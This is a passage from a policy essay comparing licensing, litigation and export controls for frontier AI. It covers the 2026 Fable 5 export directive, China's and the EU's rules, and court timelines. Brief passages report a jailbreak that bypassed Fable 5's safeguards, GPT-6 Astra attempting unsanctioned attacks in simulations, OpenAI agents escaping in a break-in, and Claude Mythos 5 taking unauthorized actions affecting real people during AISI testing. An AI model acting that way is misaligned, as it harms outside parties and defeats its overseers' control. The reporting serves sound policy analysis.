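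The letter also cited a regulation about military intelligence in certain countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela. Lutnick applied it to every foreign national and didn't explain which military uses he had in mind. He cited a second, broader authority, a statute on interim controls for emerging technologies, but it still governs exports, so it doesn't settle whether access to a model counts as an export.

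Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, was more sympathetic, calling the legal framework "facially plausible" in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026). Controls on the weights would fit the law well, but they would affect only Anthropic's foreign employees, since customers never get the weights. A stronger theory for the government is that some of the model's answers are controlled technology. If Fable 5 wrote instructions for a cyberweapon and sent them to a user in Tehran, that would look much like exporting them. But this theory supports a ban on all foreign access only if the company's filters can't block such answers, and the two sides disagreed about whether they could. Rozenshtein also pointed out that the House had passed a bill in January to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that many lawmakers thought existing law didn't cover it.

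These doubts also affect the government's leverage over other developers, which depends on those companies believing that it could send them a similar letter. Legion Legaltech sued over the directive on June 23, but the controls ended a week later.

### Was the security threat real?

David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, gave the government's case. He said a company trusted by both sides, reportedly Amazon, had found a jailbreak that bypassed Fable 5's safeguards, and he described the result as a working cyberweapon. Officials asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and Anthropic refused, according to Sacks. Bracy's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic* reports that a senior White House official told Politico the administration turned to export controls only after hours of pleading with Anthropic to cooperate. Five other companies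 testing the release also found a workaround, according to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*.

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) gives a very different account, in which the technique consisted of asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws, and found a few minor flaws that were already known. It says other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find them without any jailbreak. Anthropic doubted that any developer could stop every jailbreak, and argued that applying the government's standard to everyone would therefore halt new releases across the industry. Nearly 80 cybersecurity executives and experts urged the White House to lift the restrictions, arguing that the models were good at finding flaws but "not uniquely good", and that the order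 had taken them away from defenders.

The two accounts conflict less than they seem to. A tester who gets even a trivial result past a filter has shown that the filter can be bypassed, and officials could reasonably fear what a more determined attacker would get. But if GPT-5.5 could do the same things, taking down one product removed little of the danger, and the government should have explained why it left GPT-5.5 alone. Kessler said the decision rested on the government's own risk assessment and pointed to CAISI as the part of the department that makes such assessments. The government published neither the jailbreak nor an assessment, so outsiders can't tell who was right.

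The choice of target also looked suspicious. Anthropic was already suing the Defense Department for labeling it a "supply chain risk", and Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* noted speculation that the government was singling the company out. Nothing published proves a political motive. But Anthropic couldn't compare its treatment with its rivals', as a company can when a regulator gives reasons under a public standard.

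The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* makes the fullest case against the arrangement. It accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate, and that another administration might have acted similarly. It objects to a president holding this power in secret and without a statute. Officials could, for example, give one party's national committee early access to a powerful model before an election, deny it to the other, and tell nobody. The R Street Institute, which usually argues for less regulation, similarly criticizes the lack of notice and published criteria.

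The American arrangement resembles a license in that the government sees the product first and a company that launches against its wishes risks losing its market. But it lacks most of what makes licensing predictable. California's driverless car companies know which permits they need and how many test miles to drive, and Cruise received written grounds for its suspension and the right to a hearing. An AI developer that was not in the August meetings knows neither the threshold for review nor what counts as passing.

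### China's registration system

China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, which took effect on August 15, 2023, apply to every company that offers a generative AI service to people in mainland China. They require a security assessment and a filing for any service that could influence public opinion or mobilize people, and regulators have read that to include nearly any public chatbot. In practice the filing works as pre-market approval, although its Chinese name, *bei'an*, suggests that a company only has to notify the authorities. A company applies to its provincial internet regulator, which passes the application to the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), and can't lawfully open the service until the filing goes through.

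A technical standard from 2024, *Basic Security Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Service*, sets out what the company must test, and a national standard based on it took effect in November 2025. The 2024 version lists 31 risks in five groups. The first group covers violations of "core socialist values", such as inciting people to overthrow the state, and the others cover discrimination, commercial misconduct, violations of individual rights, and unreliable answers in sensitive fields such as medicine. The company must prepare at least 2,000 test questions covering all 31 risks and then pass three tests:

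| Test | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Answers to at least 1,000 questions drawn from the bank | At least 90% acceptable |
| Questions the service should refuse | At least 95% refused |
| Harmless questions the service should answer | No more than 5% refused |

A chatbot can therefore give 100 unacceptable answers out of 1,000 and still pass the first test. A chatbot that refused to discuss anything would get a perfect score on the second test but fail the third. The harmless questions include topics such as China's political system and history, so a company can't block every question that mentions politics. The third test is a good idea, and the American settlement on Meta's age checks has no similar test.

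The numbers in the standard are minimums, and companies reportedly far exceed them. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2024 that companies prepared between 20,000 and 70,000 questions to show that their models gave safe answers. The Financial Times reported the same year that officials were testing models themselves, and that one company took months to pass after failing its first attempt.

The measures set no deadline for a decision, and the CAC doesn't publish average approval times. Lawyers who handle applications generally tell clients to expect several months. Baidu showed its chatbot Ernie to the press in March 2023 and opened it to the general public on August 31, when the first approvals came through. The rules were new that summer, so Baidu's delay is a poor guide to the usual wait.

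The CAC counted 302 registered services by the end of 2024 and 611 by November 1, 2025. That is about 30 new registrations a month in 2025, so the review hasn't kept the market small. Companies that build an application on a registered model go through a simpler local procedure, which saves regulators from testing the same model hundreds of times. As with the FDA's list of devices, the totals don't show how many attempts failed or what companies removed from their products to pass.

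China's system shows that a government can review hundreds of AI services using a published test with numerical limits. It's a much weaker example of how to license AI for the dangers that worried the White House. The test concentrates on what a chatbot will say, so a model could pass easily and still be very good at breaking into computers. The measures also exempt research and internal use by companies that don't offer the service to the public, and they don't appear to require registration before a developer publishes a model's weights. Some of China's best models are open-weight, and anyone abroad can download them without involving a Chinese regulator.

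### Europe's duties without approval

The EU's AI Act has applied to developers of general-purpose models since August 2, 2025. Developers must keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build on their models, adopt a policy for complying with copyright law, and publish a summary of their training data. Open-weight developers are exempt from the first two duties unless their model poses "systemic risk". The act presumes systemic risk if a model's training used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, and the European Commission can designate other models.

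Developers of models with systemic risk must also assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents, protect the model against theft, and test it, including by trying to make it misbehave. They must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model reaching the threshold, or of learning that it will.

None of these duties requires a developer to get permission. A developer that expects a training run to pass 10²⁵ operations notifies the Commission, does its testing and releases the model when it chooses. The Commission doesn't have to reply, and the release can go ahead if it doesn't. Most large developers signed a voluntary Code of Practice in 2025, under which they also send the Commission's AI Office a report on the model's safety, normally by the time of release. Meta declined to sign and could still offer its models in Europe, though it has to comply with the act.

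The Commission's main powers apply afterwards. It can demand documents and evaluate a model through its interface or source code. Under Article 93 it can then request that the developer comply with the act, reduce a serious risk found in the evaluation, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A developer that refuses can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with revenue of €50 billion, the maximum would be €1.5 billion.

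The Commission could do roughly what Lutnick did on June 12, but only on grounds written into the law. The developer would normally have a right to respond first and could challenge a fine before the EU's Court of Justice. This process takes longer, which is a drawback if a model is helping criminals break into hospitals in the meantime.

These enforcement powers began only on August 2, 2026, so there is little record to judge them by. Developers have until August 2, 2027, to make models released before August 2025 comply with the act. A separate part of the act requires "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants, to be checked before sale, but companies carry out most of these checks themselves. Those rules were due to take effect in August 2026, and EU negotiators agreed in May to postpone them to December 2027, or to August 2028 for AI built into products such as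 machinery. The delay doesn't affect the duties for general-purpose models.

### Should a statute require a license?

American proposals for a licensing law predate the events of 2026. In September 2023 Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, published a framework under which an independent body would license companies that develop sophisticated general-purpose models. Two years later they introduced a narrower bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which would set up a testing program at the Department of Energy for models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the European threshold. Nobody could deploy such a model without taking part, and violations would carry penalties of at least $1 million a day. The developer would have to submit to testing and hand over information, but the bill doesn't set a score that the model must reach.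 This would make something like today's voluntary review compulsory and public. The department would also recommend a permanent system of oversight to Congress.

*Frontier AI Regulation: Managing Emerging Risks to Public Safety*, by Anderljung and colleagues (2023), is the best-known academic case for licensing. They argue that frontier models are a special problem because dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly, even after release, because misuse is hard to stop once people have access, and because models can spread quickly through theft or open publication. They propose safety standards, a duty to register and report to the government, and enforcement, which could include a license to deploy a model and possibly one to develop it. Waiting for harm is a bad strategy if one release could cause an irreversible disaster. They also acknowledge that licensing could slow innovation and favor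 established companies. Several of them worked at leading AI companies, which left the proposal open to criticism from people who suspect those companies of wanting to keep out competitors.

Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist known for his history of the FDA, and Carson Ezell tested the comparison with medicine in *An FDA for AI?* (2024). They studied approval regulation, in which a company must run required experiments and the government bases its license at least partly on the results. They found four places where it fits frontier AI badly:

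- **The product is hard to define.** A drug is a particular molecule, while a model changes whenever its developer retrains it or connects it to new tools.
- **The harms are deeply uncertain.** A drug trial measures known outcomes such as deaths or strokes, but nobody has a full list of what a general-purpose model might do wrong.
- **The risks can spread.** A bad drug mostly hurts the people who take it, whereas AI-written malware can hurt people who have never used the model.
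- **Many actors share responsibility.** One company may train a model, another adapt it and a third sell it.

The American framework already has the first problem because it doesn't define a state-of-the-art model. The FDA's change control plans would solve only part of it. Carpenter and Ezell don't rule out approval, but they think governments should first learn from lighter rules and better testing methods. For that to work, the lighter rules need to produce evidence that regulators can use, and a secret review program gives outsiders almost none.

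Other skeptics reject licensing more firmly. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks* (2023) that the cost of training a model of a given ability keeps falling, so a license would become harder to enforce each year. They would put more effort into defending the systems that criminals attack. The James Madison Institute favors voluntary testing and predicts that later administrations will use any approval requirement as a tool of political power.

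The summer of 2026 gives that prediction some support, since it showed how an administration could use control over releases against a company it was already fighting. But no licensing statute existed. Officials used export law instead, without the deadlines, published standards and hearings that a licensing statute could have required. The lack of a licensing law therefore didn't keep the government out of release decisions. A skeptic could answer that Congress should close the loophole by stating that remote access isn't an export. That would protect companies from a repeat of June 12, but it would also remove the only tool the government has used to stop a release. Supporters of the change would have to argue that no model will ever justify stopping its release.

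Some skeptics have moved toward a middle position. Out of Control's *What's Worse Than an "FDA for AI"?* had opposed formal licensing and described the action against Anthropic as much worse. It now calls for a balanced statute with clear standards, run by civilian officials. Days before the letter, Dario Amodei of Anthropic had argued that the government should be able to block a model that outside assessment finds unacceptably dangerous, with safeguards against political favoritism. The Center for American Progress would give the president a clear but temporary power to restrict a model, subject to mandatory disclosure, judicial review and possibly a congressional override.

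A temporary power to stop a release is weaker than the license Anderljung and colleagues describe. The developer can launch unless officials act, so the government carries the burden, as a plaintiff does in court. Such a power would suit a danger that officials discover late, as they say happened with Fable 5, but does little about one that only a required test would reveal. Congress could combine the two by requiring every developer above a threshold to submit to testing and allowing the release unless the government objects by a deadline. The Center for American Progress names two bills introduced in 2026, the Frontier Act and the AI Kill Switch Act, as early attempts at such rules. Congress had passed neither by mid-November.

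## Which is faster, and what happens during the wait?

Licensing stops a dangerous product sooner than a lawsuit, because it blocks every product, safe or not, until the review ends, while a lawsuit blocks nothing until a judge acts. Which delay does more harm depends partly on how long each process takes to impose a first restriction, settle on a lasting rule, and change that rule when the product changes.

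### The wait for a first restriction

Regulators can move quickly even against a product already on sale. California suspended Cruise's permits 22 days after its crash, and the Commerce Department gave Anthropic about 90 minutes.

A judge can issue a TRO within days, as in Doe's case against OpenAI, but a preliminary injunction usually takes months. Law Street Media's *Report Reveals High Bar for Preliminary Injunctions* draws on more than 12,000 federal orders. On average, judges ruled about two months after the plaintiff filed the motion, and denied 63% of requests outright. Contested motions seem to take longer. In Arizona, the litigation data firm LegalMetric found an average of 3.6 months in trademark cases and 4.7 months in a smaller sample of patent cases. A dispute over how an AI model works would be at least as technical as a patent case, so four or five months seems a fair guess.

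These figures leave out the time before anyone files. Doe sued almost five months after she reported her stalker to OpenAI.

### The wait for a lasting rule

Trials are much slower. According to U.S. Courts' *Judicial Caseload Profile* (2026), the median federal civil case that reached trial in the year to June 2026 took 33.7 months to get there. In Washington, D.C., where Meta is fighting the FTC, the median was 66.4 months. Even in the quickest courts, the 2025 median was 16.4 months in southern Florida and 17.9 in eastern Virginia, according to Tata (2026) in *2 'Rocket Dockets' And The Rules That Propel Them*. These figures exclude state courts, but New Mexico's suit against Meta took a similar time, 32 months from filing to the order on Meta's apps.

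Of the 355,243 federal civil cases that ended in the year to September 2025, only 1,462 (0.4%) reached trial, according to U.S. Courts' *Median Time Intervals From Filing to Disposition of Civil Cases Terminated* (2025). A lasting rule for an AI company is therefore more likely to come from a settlement than from a trial, and the company has some control over when it settles.

The FDA's *Quarterly Update on Medical Device Performance Goals* (2026) shows how long pre-market review takes. These are rounded averages for applications from fiscal year 2024, nearly all of which the agency had decided by June 2026:

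| Route | Days with the FDA | Days with the company | Total days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 510(k) | 75 | 69 | 144 |
| De Novo | 121 | 126 | 248 |
| PMA, without an outside panel | 171 | 149 | 320 |

During roughly half the wait, the company is answering the agency's questions or supplying missing evidence. A company can shorten that part by submitting a better application. The table covers all devices, and AI devices may take a little longer. Innolitics' *Q2 2026 AI/ML FDA Clearances and De Novos* (2026) reports a median of 170.5 days for AI devices that went through an ordinary 510(k) that quarter.

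A regulator takes about five to eleven months if a legislature has already set up the licensing system, and a court takes nearly three years. The time needed to set one up varies. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021 and gained its enforcement powers over general-purpose models in August 2026, more than five years later. China went from draft rules to rules in force in about four months in 2023. A plaintiff can sue immediately under existing law, but a court needs a new case for each new defendant, while a regulator with a licensing system in place can handle each new company in months.

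Frontier developers move faster than either courts or licensing regulators. OpenAI released its main models an average of 56 days apart from GPT-5 in August 2025 to GPT-5.6 in July 2026, with gaps of 28 to 98 days, according to release dates listed by Epoch AI, a research group. Anthropic's Opus models came about 71 days apart over nearly the same period. Segreto (2026) found in *The Release Clock* that seven developers together released a flagship model every 14 days on average in 2025 and every 8 days in the first half of 2026, though what counts as a flagship is a matter of judgment.

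At its release pace, OpenAI would put out about 18 new versions during the median wait for a federal trial, and two or three during an average 510(k) review. The FDA doesn't plan to close that gap. Its target for the total time of a 510(k) will be 112 days in fiscal year 2032, and its PMA target will stay at 285 days, according to Innolitics' *MDUFA VI vs. MDUFA V*. The 30-day review in the White House framework would be short enough to fit between two releases.

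### Changing the rule when the product changes

Under Rule 60(b)(5) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a judge can relax an order if "applying it prospectively is no longer equitable". The leading case is *Rufo v. Inmates of Suffolk County Jail* (1992). Officials in Boston had agreed in a 1979 consent decree to build a jail with single cells for people awaiting trial. By 1989 there were more detainees than the plan allowed for, and the sheriff asked to put two in a cell. The Supreme Court held that a party seeking a change must show that the facts or the law have changed significantly, and that the proposed change suits the new circumstances. The Court ruled two and a half years after the sheriff's request, and it only sent the question back to the trial judge.

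*Rufo* also held that a party ordinarily can't get a consent decree modified because of a development it expected when it signed. This could be a problem for AI developers, because they expect to release new models within months. A company that wants room for new models should negotiate a decree that includes a procedure for them.

Plaintiffs can ask for tougher terms too. In *United States v. United Shoe Machinery* (1968), the Supreme Court held that the government could seek stronger measures if an antitrust order had failed to achieve its purpose. The order in that case was 15 years old by then. California judges can modify an injunction when the facts or the law have materially changed, or when justice requires it. A judge can approve a change much more quickly if both sides agree to it.

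Careful wording can make all of this unnecessary. Suppose a decree requires Finch to show a crisis line whenever a teenager types a message about self-harm, and Finch then adds voice calls. The parents would probably lose a contempt motion over a call, because the decree covers only typed messages. They would have to ask the judge to extend it, and teenagers would keep using the new feature in the meantime. A decree that covered messages "in any form, on any successor product" would apply to voice calls immediately.

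Regulators have quicker procedures for changes that a company requests. Makers of devices with a PMA can use a "real-time supplement" for minor changes. The FDA decided 275 of these from fiscal year 2024 under its performance goals, 273 of them within 90 days of agency time. A company changing its own cleared device can sometimes use a Special 510(k), and Innolitics found a median of 29 days for the 12 AI devices that took this route in the second quarter of 2026. Some of those changes were substantial, such as new outputs or a different group of patients. But 29 days is half of OpenAI's average gap between models, so an approved change control plan would still save time.

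Changes that the company opposes take longer. San Francisco asked for better reporting rules for driverless cars about three years before California adopted them. There can also be good reasons not to reopen a decision. In *Approval regulation and learning, with application to timing of merger control*, Ottaviani and Wickelgren (2024) model a regulator that learns more about an activity only after it begins, when it is hard to undo, and work out when the regulator should commit in advance not to review it again. That commitment would make little sense for a hosted chatbot, since its developer can usually go back to an earlier version easily.

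### A simple model of the cost of waiting

Suppose companies are ready to launch 100 companion chatbots, and a share *p* of them is unsafe. Each safe chatbot brings a benefit *b* per month, and each unsafe one does net harm *h* per month. A regulator would review all of them for *R* months and then block the unsafe ones. A court would stop only the unsafe ones, after *C* months. The average cost per chatbot is then:

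- under review, the lost benefit, (1 − *p*) × *b* × *R*;
- under lawsuits, the harm before the court acts, *p* × *h* × *C*.

The two costs are equal when *p* = *bR* ÷ (*bR* + *hC*). Review costs less than lawsuits when the share of unsafe products is above this value, and more when it is below.

Suppose each safe chatbot provides $1 million of benefit a month, each unsafe one does $10 million of harm a month, and review takes five months. Assume a plaintiff needs four months to notice the problem and sue, and four more to win a preliminary injunction, so *C* is eight. If three of the 100 chatbots are unsafe, review costs 97 × $1 million × 5, or $485 million, in lost benefits. Lawsuits cost 3 × $10 million × 8, or $240 million, in harm, so they are the better choice. The break-even share of unsafe chatbots is 5 ÷ (5 + 80), or 5.9%.

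The next table shows how the break-even share changes. The 38 months in the last row are four months to sue plus 34 to reach trial.

| Review time | Time until a court acts | Harm equals benefit | Harm is 10 times benefit | Harm is 100 times benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 8 months | 11% | 1.2% | 0.12% |
| 5 months | 8 months | 38% | 5.9% | 0.62% |
| 5 months | 38 months | 12% | 1.3% | 0.13% |

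Shortening the review to one month helps the case for licensing about as much as making plaintiffs wait for trial.

The benefit figure is easy to exaggerate. If an older version stays on sale, users miss only the improvement during the delay. People who waited for GPT-5.6 could still use GPT-5.5. The harm figure should likewise count only the harm that the new version adds.

### Where the model fails

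In the model, harm is assumed to stop when the court acts. But a judge can't recall an open-weight model, and if criminals go on using it for ten years, *C* is effectively 120 months and the break-even share falls from 5.9% to 0.4%. Bray (2026) argues in the *Notre Dame Law Review* that preliminary injunctions are useful when one side can exploit the slowness of litigation to narrow what the court can order later. Publishing a model's weights before trial would do that. A plaintiff could ask the judge to block publication until trial, but only if they learned of the plan in time. Regulatory delay can also do permanent damage, for example to a patient whose tumor grows while the FDA reviews the software that would have found it.

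Courts also miss unsafe products. If judges denied injunctions against unsafe chatbots at the average rate of 63%, and those plaintiffs had to wait for trial, the average time until a court acted would rise from 8 months to about 27. The harm from three unsafe chatbots would rise from $240 million to about $807 million, making review cheaper than lawsuits. Judges should do better than average when a product is dangerous, but the figure leaves out products that nobody sues over. A judge who wrongly halted two safe chatbots for the 30 months before trial would add $60 million to the cost of lawsuits.

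Reviewers make mistakes too. *Navigating FDA's AI Revolution* (2025), a consultancy's account of the 903 AI devices described earlier, reports a median of 1.2 years between authorization and recall. Wrong refusals are harder to count because nobody sees how the refused product would have performed. Of the 72 De Novo applications the FDA accepted from fiscal year 2024, it granted 29 and declined 18, and the other 25 were withdrawn or deleted. These totals don't show how many of the 43 unsuccessful devices were safe.

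A quick review that misses a lot can still be better than a slow one that misses little. Suppose a one-month review catches half of the three unsafe chatbots, a five-month review catches 90%, and courts stop the rest after eight months:

| | Benefit lost | Harm done | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lawsuits only | $0 | $240 million | $240 million |
| One-month review | $97 million | $120 million | $217 million |
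| Five-month review | $485 million | $24 million | $509 million |

This agrees with *Regulation with Experimentation* (Henry, Loseto and Ottaviani, 2022), which compares liability, withdrawal and authorization and concludes that authorization should be lenient wherever governments use it. But the ranking reverses if the harm lasts ten years whatever a court does. The totals become $3.6 billion for lawsuits only, $1.9 billion for the one-month review and $845 million for the five-month review. A slow, thorough review is therefore easiest to justify for models that could do lasting damage, and hard to justify for ordinary chatbots.

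Finally, the threat of lawsuits can reduce the share of unsafe products. Suppose eight of the 100 chatbots would be unsafe if nobody could sue. At that rate, lawsuits would cost $640 million and review $460 million. If fear of a lawsuit led the makers of four of them to add safeguards before launch, the cost of lawsuits would fall to $320 million. Review also encourages safeguards, but every safe chatbot still has to wait for it.

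Figueroa, Guadalupi and Lemus (2026), in *Regulation and responsible innovation*, model a company that can spend its resources on developing a product or investigating its harms, while the regulator can act only after launch. If the regulator allows products whose harms are unknown, discovering a harm would only get the company fined, so it has no reason to look. If the regulator bans such products, the company might look in order to avoid the ban, but not if the fine for a known harm would take all its profit. The analysis covers products that a company can't easily modify, so it fits open-weight AI models better than hosted ones. Lawsuits may give companies more reason to look, because an injured user can prove harm even if the company never investigated. This applies only to harms that users notice and can trace to the product.

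Competition weakens the incentive further. Figueroa and colleagues find that each company investigates less when rivals are racing for the same market, although total investigation can still rise because more companies take part. At the pace Segreto measured in early 2026, a developer that spent an extra month on testing could expect three or four flagship releases from the seven laboratories during that month.

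## Who can better judge whether a system is safe, a court or an agency?

A court is good at finding out what one company did, because it can make the company hand over its files and its engineers testify under oath. An agency with permanent testers is better at judging what a new model can do, because it can run the same tests on every model and compare the results. Neither can yet show that a frontier model is safe. In late 2026 outside evaluators could prove that some models were dangerously good at hacking, but they couldn't rule out harmful tendencies that a developer had failed to find.

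### How a judge learns the technology

An American judge learns about a technology mainly from the two sides in a case. Each hires experts, who write reports and face questions from the other side's lawyers. The questioning exposes weak reasoning, but each side picks experts who agree with it, so a judge who has never trained a model may hear two confident and opposite accounts.

The judge first decides which experts may testify. Under Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, the side offering an expert must show that the testimony probably rests on sufficient facts and reliable methods. In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), a case about a morning sickness drug that parents blamed for birth defects, the Supreme Court suggested that judges ask whether the expert's theory is testable, whether other scientists have reviewed it, how often the method is wrong, and whether specialists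 accept it.

California judges also screen expert testimony. In *Sargon Enterprises v. University of Southern California* (2012), the state supreme court upheld a judge's decision to exclude the testimony of an expert who had compared a small dental implant company with the industry's leaders and estimated its lost profits at as much as $1 billion.

A count of how often Finch's chatbot missed scripted messages about self-harm would easily pass this screening. An estimate of the chance that AI will cause a catastrophe has no known error rate, so the nonprofits suing the five developers may struggle to get one admitted at trial. Judges are usually less strict at the preliminary injunction stage, when they have incomplete evidence and the least time to examine it, so weak science is most likely to be considered then.

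A federal judge can also appoint a neutral expert, but a Federal Judicial Center survey published in 1993 found that only about a fifth of federal trial judges had ever done so. In the best-known example, Judge Sam Pointer appointed four scientists in 1996 to review the evidence in the litigation over silicone breast implants. Two years later they reported that the evidence did not support a link between implants and diseases of the immune system. By then Dow Corning, a leading manufacturer, had been in bankruptcy for three years.

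The court's greatest advantage is discovery, the stage of a lawsuit in which each side can demand the other's documents and question its staff under oath. The New Mexico judge knew how long the heaviest teenage users spent on Facebook because the evidence included Meta's own data. In its suit over the Hugging Face break-in, California could obtain what OpenAI's engineers wrote to each other before the agents escaped. An evaluator who works by invitation sees only what the company chooses to share. But discovery normally begins only after someone has sued, and a plaintiff whose case fails at the outset, as Hunt's did, generally gets nothing.

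### Fuller's objection and Chayes's reply

The legal philosopher Lon Fuller argued in *The Forms and Limits of Adjudication* (1978) that some problems don't suit courts however good the evidence is. In his view, courts are distinctive because the people affected by a decision take part by presenting proofs and arguments. This works when a judge can settle the issues one at a time, but it works badly for what he called a "polycentric" problem, in which each part of the answer changes all the others. One of his examples was assigning the players on a football team to positions, since moving one player changes the best place for the rest.

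Suppose a court orders a developer to tighten its filter against hacking requests. Each month the model receives 10,000 malicious requests and 10 million legitimate ones. The old filter stopped 99% of the malicious requests and wrongly refused 5% of the legitimate ones, while the new filter stops 99.9% and wrongly refuses 10%. The new filter therefore stops 90 more malicious requests a month and refuses 500,000 more legitimate ones. Some of the refused users are security staff trying to fix flaws, and some of the attackers switch to a rival's model. The plaintiff represents hacking victims and the company represents itself, but nobody in court represents the legitimate users who are refused.

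Fuller accepted that almost every lawsuit raises some issues that can't be settled separately, so his objection to using courts depends on how far such issues dominate the case. He also criticized agencies that behave like courts, such as the American boards that awarded airline routes and broadcasting licenses after trial-like hearings. A licensing agency avoids his objection only if it does what a court can't easily do, such as consulting everyone affected, trying a rule on a small scale and revising it.

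Abram Chayes, a law professor at Harvard, defended judges who took on such problems in *The Role of the Judge in Public Law Litigation* (1976). By then, federal judges were desegregating schools and reforming prisons. They heard from many groups, encouraged the parties to negotiate a plan, and supervised it for years. Chayes thought judges had advantages in this work because they are fairly free of political pressure, they can fit a remedy to one place, and the parties have strong reasons to bring them information that a bureaucracy might filter out. Judges also have to respond to a complaint, which an agency can ignore.

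The AI cases show that last advantage. Doe says her report to OpenAI had no visible result, but a judge ruled within days of her lawsuit, whereas California's utilities commission could dismiss San Francisco's reports about Cruise. The New Mexico judge also worked much as Chayes described, building most of his order from Meta's own proposals. But Chayes's judges were usually correcting an institution that was already violating people's rights, so his defense is much weaker when a judge must predict what a future model might do.

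### What a permanent staff adds

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body set up in 2023, says it studied more than 30 frontier systems in about two years. It can give a new model a test that older models failed, and build a harder test when that one becomes too easy. An expert in a lawsuit would usually examine one company's models for one case. Repeated dealings also give a company a reason to be honest, because it will need the same officials' cooperation for its next product. That reason is stronger when the officials can withhold permission, but Cruise still left the worst part of its crash out of what it told them.

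AISI can't withhold permission, and it depends on companies for access to their unreleased models. The same is true of CAISI, the Commerce Department's center, which NIST says evaluates models before release "on a voluntary basis". Of the three main public bodies that evaluate frontier models, only the European Commission's AI Office has the legal power to demand access.

They also differ in size. AISI reported having more than 30 researchers in May 2024, and by 2025 it had more than 100 technical staff and about £66 million a year. The AI Office had more than 125 staff in 2025, though many of them do other work, such as promoting European AI, and it started with about €46.5 million. The American center has much less money. Congress gave it $10 million for fiscal year 2026, according to *NIST Receives $55 Million for AI Safety Standards and Research* (Almeida, 2026). The think tank IFP puts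 the center's operating budget at $15 million, which would pay for 50 people at $300,000 each and leave nothing for computing.

FedScoop's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation* reports that Representative Jay Obernolte, who sponsors a bill to write the center into law, thinks it needs close to $100 million a year. A House committee approved the bill in June, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). A large budget wouldn't give the center the power to demand a model from a developer. If a licensing law gave it that power without a budget, it would still have to rely on the developers' own tests.

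### Capture and political pressure

An agency is captured when it comes to serve the industry it regulates. This can happen without corruption if the agency depends on the industry for technical expertise. The Federal Aviation Administration authorized Boeing employees to do much of the safety certification of the 737 MAX on its behalf. After two crashes killed 346 people, a House committee concluded in 2020 that the agency's oversight had been grossly insufficient. Regulating frontier AI carries a similar risk, because the developers employ most of the people who understand their models.

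Asking one agency to both promote and police an industry makes capture more likely. Congress split up the Atomic Energy Commission in 1974 partly for this reason. The American AI center now has both jobs. The AI Safety Institute became CAISI in June 2025, a change that the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* called "pro-innovation", and has since been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, its tasks include both testing models for risks such as cyberattacks and chemical weapons and guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments.

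There is also evidence of direct pressure on the center. In June 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that the White House was reining it in. In a letter, Senator Budd's office (2026) cited reports that officials had told the center to stop publishing its findings, and asked the White House to let it publish where possible. The center published more evaluations that summer, but those on NIST's list are of Chinese models.

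Britain's AISI looks more independent. It relies on OpenAI for access, yet in September it reported that GPT-6 Astra attempted unsanctioned attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models did.

Judges face fewer of these pressures, but Chayes was writing about federal judges, who serve for life. Many of the important AI cases are in the state courts of California and New Mexico, where trial judges stand for election. A judge can still ignore an angry company or governor more safely than the head of a small agency can, because neither the company nor the governor can cut the judge's budget over one ruling.

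### What the UK's hacking tests proved

On December 1, 2026, AISI published results from Zero Energy, a simulated company network that it had spent five months building and securing. Earlier test networks contained a weak point for models to find, but AISI planted none in this one. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra broke into the network in all 12 attempts and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol always failed. GPT-6.2 Astra's median attempt took 15.4 hours and cost $168.

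This is strong evidence by the standards of *Daubert*, and an expert could explain it to a judge in an afternoon. Other testers could repeat the experiment, and the result has a measurable uncertainty. By the same reasoning as the 3 ÷ *n* rule, after 12 successes in 12 attempts we can be 95% confident that the true success rate on this network is above about 78%.

The test couldn't establish how often the model would succeed against a real company. The simulation had no security team watching, and a setup error gave the model a head start, as Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out. The testers had also turned off the model's safeguards against hacking requests. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) warns that the results therefore don't reflect how the models perform in public use, where those safeguards are on. A plaintiff seeking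 an injunction would still have to show that someone was likely to get past the safeguards and cause harm, while a licensing agency would already have enough evidence to require strong safeguards as a condition of approval.

AISI also thought the results supported OpenAI's decision to rate both models "Critical" for hacking, the top level on the company's own scale. That level includes models that can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets given only a general goal. AISI had tested GPT-6.2 Astra before its launch, but OpenAI wrote the threshold, decided that the model met it, and chose to release it with safeguards.

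Tests also go out of date quickly. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that "we expected this range to hold for a lot longer". Until Claude Mythos Preview did so in April, no model had beaten even the institute's small, weakly defended network.

Testing can itself be dangerous. In 9 of 43 runs of an earlier AISI test, Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorized actions that affected real people and organizations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). AISI had deliberately given the model internet access, which was its normal practice then but no longer is.

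### What METR could conclude about hidden risks

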